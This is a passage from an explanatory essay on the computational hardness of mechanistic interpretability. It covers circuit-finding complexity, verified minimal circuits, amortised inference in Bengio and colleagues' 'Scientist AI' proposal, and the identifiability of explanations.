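| Do some k or fewer suffice for the output? | NP-complete | NP^NP-complete |
| Can removing k or fewer change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can k or fewer produce another input's output if they take their activations from that input? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Do some k or fewer include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the removal of any k or fewer from a set H? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
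| How many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which ones respond to one set of inputs but not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |

These searches remain hard in shallow networks. Finding a small sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the parameters include the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, the size of its weights and the size of the circuit. The problem is therefore almost certainly not fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that no algorithm can confine the exponential growth in running time to these parameters. The parameters do not include the network's width. If both depth and width were small, the whole network would be small enough to try every subset of its neurons.

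Testing robustness is easier. If the set H has 20 neurons, it has only about a million subsets to try removing, however large the rest of the network is. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of H for given inputs, and for all inputs if the number of input neurons is also small.

They also define an easier goal, a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a sufficient circuit with at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. A binary search finds one for a given input:

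1. Put the neurons in some order. The whole network gives the right output, and a circuit with no neurons is assumed not to.
2. Remove the first half of the neurons. If the rest still give the right output, try removing more. If they do not, try removing fewer.
3. Keep halving the range until removing one more neuron changes the output from right to wrong.

For a network of a million neurons, this takes about 20 runs. The result can be much larger than necessary, because the search identifies only one essential neuron and none of the others may be needed.

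### Circuits with proofs

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for smaller circuits and prove that they stay faithful when the input changes. They distinguish four kinds of minimality using a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Its output is the exclusive "or" (XOR) of the components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ equals x₂, v₂ and v₃ equal x₁, v₄ and v₅ equal x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The output is x₂ because v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and v₆ has no effect.

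| Kind of circuit | Requirement, besides giving the right output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Smallest | No circuit with fewer components works | v₁ |

An algorithm that removes components one at a time can get stuck at the circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃}. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves {v₁}, which works. As with probabilistic explanations of classifiers, adding a component can turn a correct circuit into an incorrect one.

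Hadad and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a circuit to work for a whole range of values of the components outside it. Adding a component to a working circuit then cannot break it, because the addition only reduces the ways the components outside can vary. Removing components one at a time, whenever the circuit still works without them, therefore ends with a subset-minimal circuit. Their proof assumes that values the components can take separately can also occur together in any combination. The components of a real network may depend on one another too strongly for this to hold.

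To check a circuit, the method places a copy of it beside the full network and gives both the same input. A verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then bounds the difference between their outputs over a continuous region of inputs. The first experiment set the components outside the circuit to zero and required the outputs to differ by less than a tolerance δ throughout small neighbourhoods of selected images. It used vision models from benchmarks for verification software. The components were neurons for MNIST (handwritten digits) and convolutional filters, which detect local patterns, for the other datasets.

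| Dataset | Size with sampling | Time | Robust circuits | Size with proof | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 16.5 | 0.23 s | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 0.31 s | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 0.11 s | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (taxiing aircraft) | 5.8 | 0.01 s | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The sizes and times are averages over 100 batches of images, with one circuit per batch. The circuits found with proofs were all robust by construction and only slightly larger than those found by sampling, but each took minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second. Certifying circuits against changes in the components outside them took longer, about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

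The proofs cover only the chosen neighbourhoods and tolerance, so a circuit may still fail on a very different image. Hadad and colleagues also acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models. Within these limits, verifiers can provide exact guarantees for trained networks even though the general problem is hard.

Researchers can sometimes prove that a circuit is the smallest possible. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the whole network's behaviour. If adding components never breaks a circuit, every working circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, and the smallest collection with this property is a smallest circuit. Finding that collection is NP-hard, but existing solvers are often fast. Hadad and colleagues listed only blocking sets of up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit.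 In some runs, their removal algorithm had found a circuit whose size equalled this bound, so no smaller one could exist.

### Do trained networks resemble the worst case?

Adolfi and colleagues argue that worst-case analysis is justified because little is known about the structure of the networks people want to explain. They accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but believe the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Existing methods often find different circuits for the same behaviour, and these circuits may match the network on test data but not on other data.

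These failures are weak evidence that the instances are hard. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a well-known automated method suits the search for quasi-minimal circuits because it removes components one at a time whenever the effect is small. Such a method can return a poor circuit even when a better one is easy to find, as the six-component network shows. The lower bounds of Hadad and colleagues are more direct evidence, because they sometimes prove that a simple algorithm has found the best answer. But they come from small vision models, and larger networks may behave differently.

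General-purpose language models provide a stronger argument for the pessimistic view. If a model can reliably check whether an assignment satisfies a formula in its prompt, finding an assignment that makes it answer "yes" means solving SAT for that formula. An ordinary trained model therefore contains hard instances, at least up to the size of formula it can check without mistakes. This does not show that questions about refusals or harmful answers are equally hard. The third premise has to be tested for each system and kind of query, and nobody has done this for most of them.

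### Training a network to answer the queries

Adolfi and colleagues prove that many circuit searches have no efficient algorithm that always finds a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, and none that can get as close to the smallest size, in relative terms, as the user likes. They also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm, such as one that gives the right answer with high probability on every network. These results concern guarantees over every possible network, so an approximation may still work well on the networks that matter. For example, random sampling quickly certifies the most probable explanation when the distribution over explanations has low min-entropy.

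Another approach is amortised inference, which trains a neural network to answer queries directly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes it central to a proposal for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. The system would have two parts, a world model that generates theories about the causes of the observations and an inference machine that estimates the probability of any answer to a question, averaged over all plausible theories.

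In their example, finding the probability of rain given wet grass requires summing over snow, sprinklers and every other possible cause. Amortised inference replaces this sum with one run of the trained network, or a few runs if the system reasons step by step. The heavy computation moves to training, where the inference machine learns from many synthetic examples that the world model generates. Training is worthwhile if the network then answers enough queries, and it can use as many examples as computing power allows.

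Bengio and colleagues choose training objectives that make the network's probabilities exactly match those of the world model if the error falls to zero on all possible cases. They expect the answers to improve as computing power increases, because a larger network can come closer to this unique solution. But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and a finite network may give wrong answers without any sign of error.

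The refusal example shows how this can happen. The joint probability of the cause and the refusal is 0.06 for "safety rule" and 0.04 for "misreading". One form of the objective multiplies the network's probability for a cause by a learned estimate of the refusal's total probability, then compares the result with the joint probability. If training never includes "misreading", the network can learn a total of 0.06 and give "safety rule" a probability of 1. The error is then zero on every case in training, since 1 × 0.06 = 0.06, but the correct probability is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.04) = 0.6.

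Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that only trying every possible theory could rule out such omissions. They suggest including all existing scientific theories among the candidates, so that the system at least considers every explanation already proposed. For smaller errors, they suggest putting confidence intervals around the predicted probabilities. A system that blocks actions above a certain probability of harm could then compare the upper end of the interval with that threshold. An interval estimated from cases like those in training may still fail to account for an explanation that training never reached.

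Longer training cannot fully remove worst-case hardness. A Bayesian network can be built with n two-valued variables, a node for every possible clause of three literals, and a switch that turns each clause on or off. With 50 variables it has 156,800 clauses, which is large but manageable. Evidence about the switches can select any formula with three literals per clause, and the probability that all the selected clauses are true is above zero exactly when the formula has a solution. An inference machine that estimated this probability within a fixed factor for every setting of the switches would therefore solve SAT for all these formulas.

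Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that if such machines existed for every n and their size grew only polynomially with n, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. So a machine of practical size, however long it is trained, must presumably give bad answers to some queries about some models, though nobody may ever ask those queries.

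It also matters whether a user can check the answer. As with the neural solvers described earlier, a poor proposal does little harm if its probability is easy to compute. Checking a predicted probability is harder, because it may require the sum the network was trained to avoid computing. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have so far tried these methods only on specialised theories with short descriptions, not at the scale of the largest AI systems.

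### Exact answers about an inaccurate model

Even if all four premises were false and every query were easy, an explanation could still be wrong, because the answer describes a model, which may not match the system. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats every explanation as a surrogate model, a simpler description that should answer certain questions as the system would. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis without the necessary statistical correction found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions.

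In this framework, an explanatory task has three parts: a distribution μ over questions, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure D of the difference between two answers. The questions may be about what the system does, or what it would do if someone changed part of it. The risk of an explanation e is its average error:

L(e) = E over q of D(system's answer to q, e's answer to q), with q drawn from μ

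If even the best permitted explanation has a high risk, searching more thoroughly will not help, because the set of permitted explanations is unsuitable. For example, if a system's features depend strongly on one another, a model that treats them as independent may answer queries quickly and exactly but still give the wrong cause for an output. More computation can reduce errors in answering queries, but it cannot correct the model's false assumption that the features are independent.

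An accurate measurement can also support the wrong conclusion. One experiment in the paper used probes, simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from a network's internal activations, to tell whether film reviews were positive. The network was BERT, a Google language model. At every layer, the probes did much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained model's middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Much of the information is already in the word representations and survives even random processing. Comparing the probes only with guessing would have wrongly suggested that this information came from training.

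### Several explanations that fit equally well

More than one explanation can have zero risk. A task is identifiable if exactly one permitted explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researchers have agreed to ignore. In the paper's simplest counterexample, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy a binary input X. The output is A ∨ B, so either node is enough to make the output equal X.

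Suppose X is 1 with probability 1/2. A circuit keeps some of the system's nodes and sets the others to 0. The table shows how often each circuit's output differs from the system's, both with no intervention and when someone forces a node to a particular value. Forcing a node outside the circuit doesn't change the circuit's output.

| Nodes in the circuit | No intervention | A forced to 0 | A forced to 1 | B forced to 0 | B forced to 1 |
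|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits have zero risk: A alone, B alone, and both together. The first two tie for smallest, and no rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. An exact algorithm might return A with a proof that no smaller circuit exists, and a user could wrongly conclude that B plays no part. With the interventions included, only the circuit with both nodes has zero risk, so the task becomes identifiable.

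When a task is not identifiable, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of equally good explanations instead of choosing one arbitrarily. This can make the task computationally hard again, since even counting a network's sufficient circuits is #P-complete. Adding interventions can shrink the set but requires more measurements, and in a large network it may not be clear which interventions would distinguish the candidates. Some backup pathways may become active only in certain contexts, so an experiment in the wrong context would miss them.
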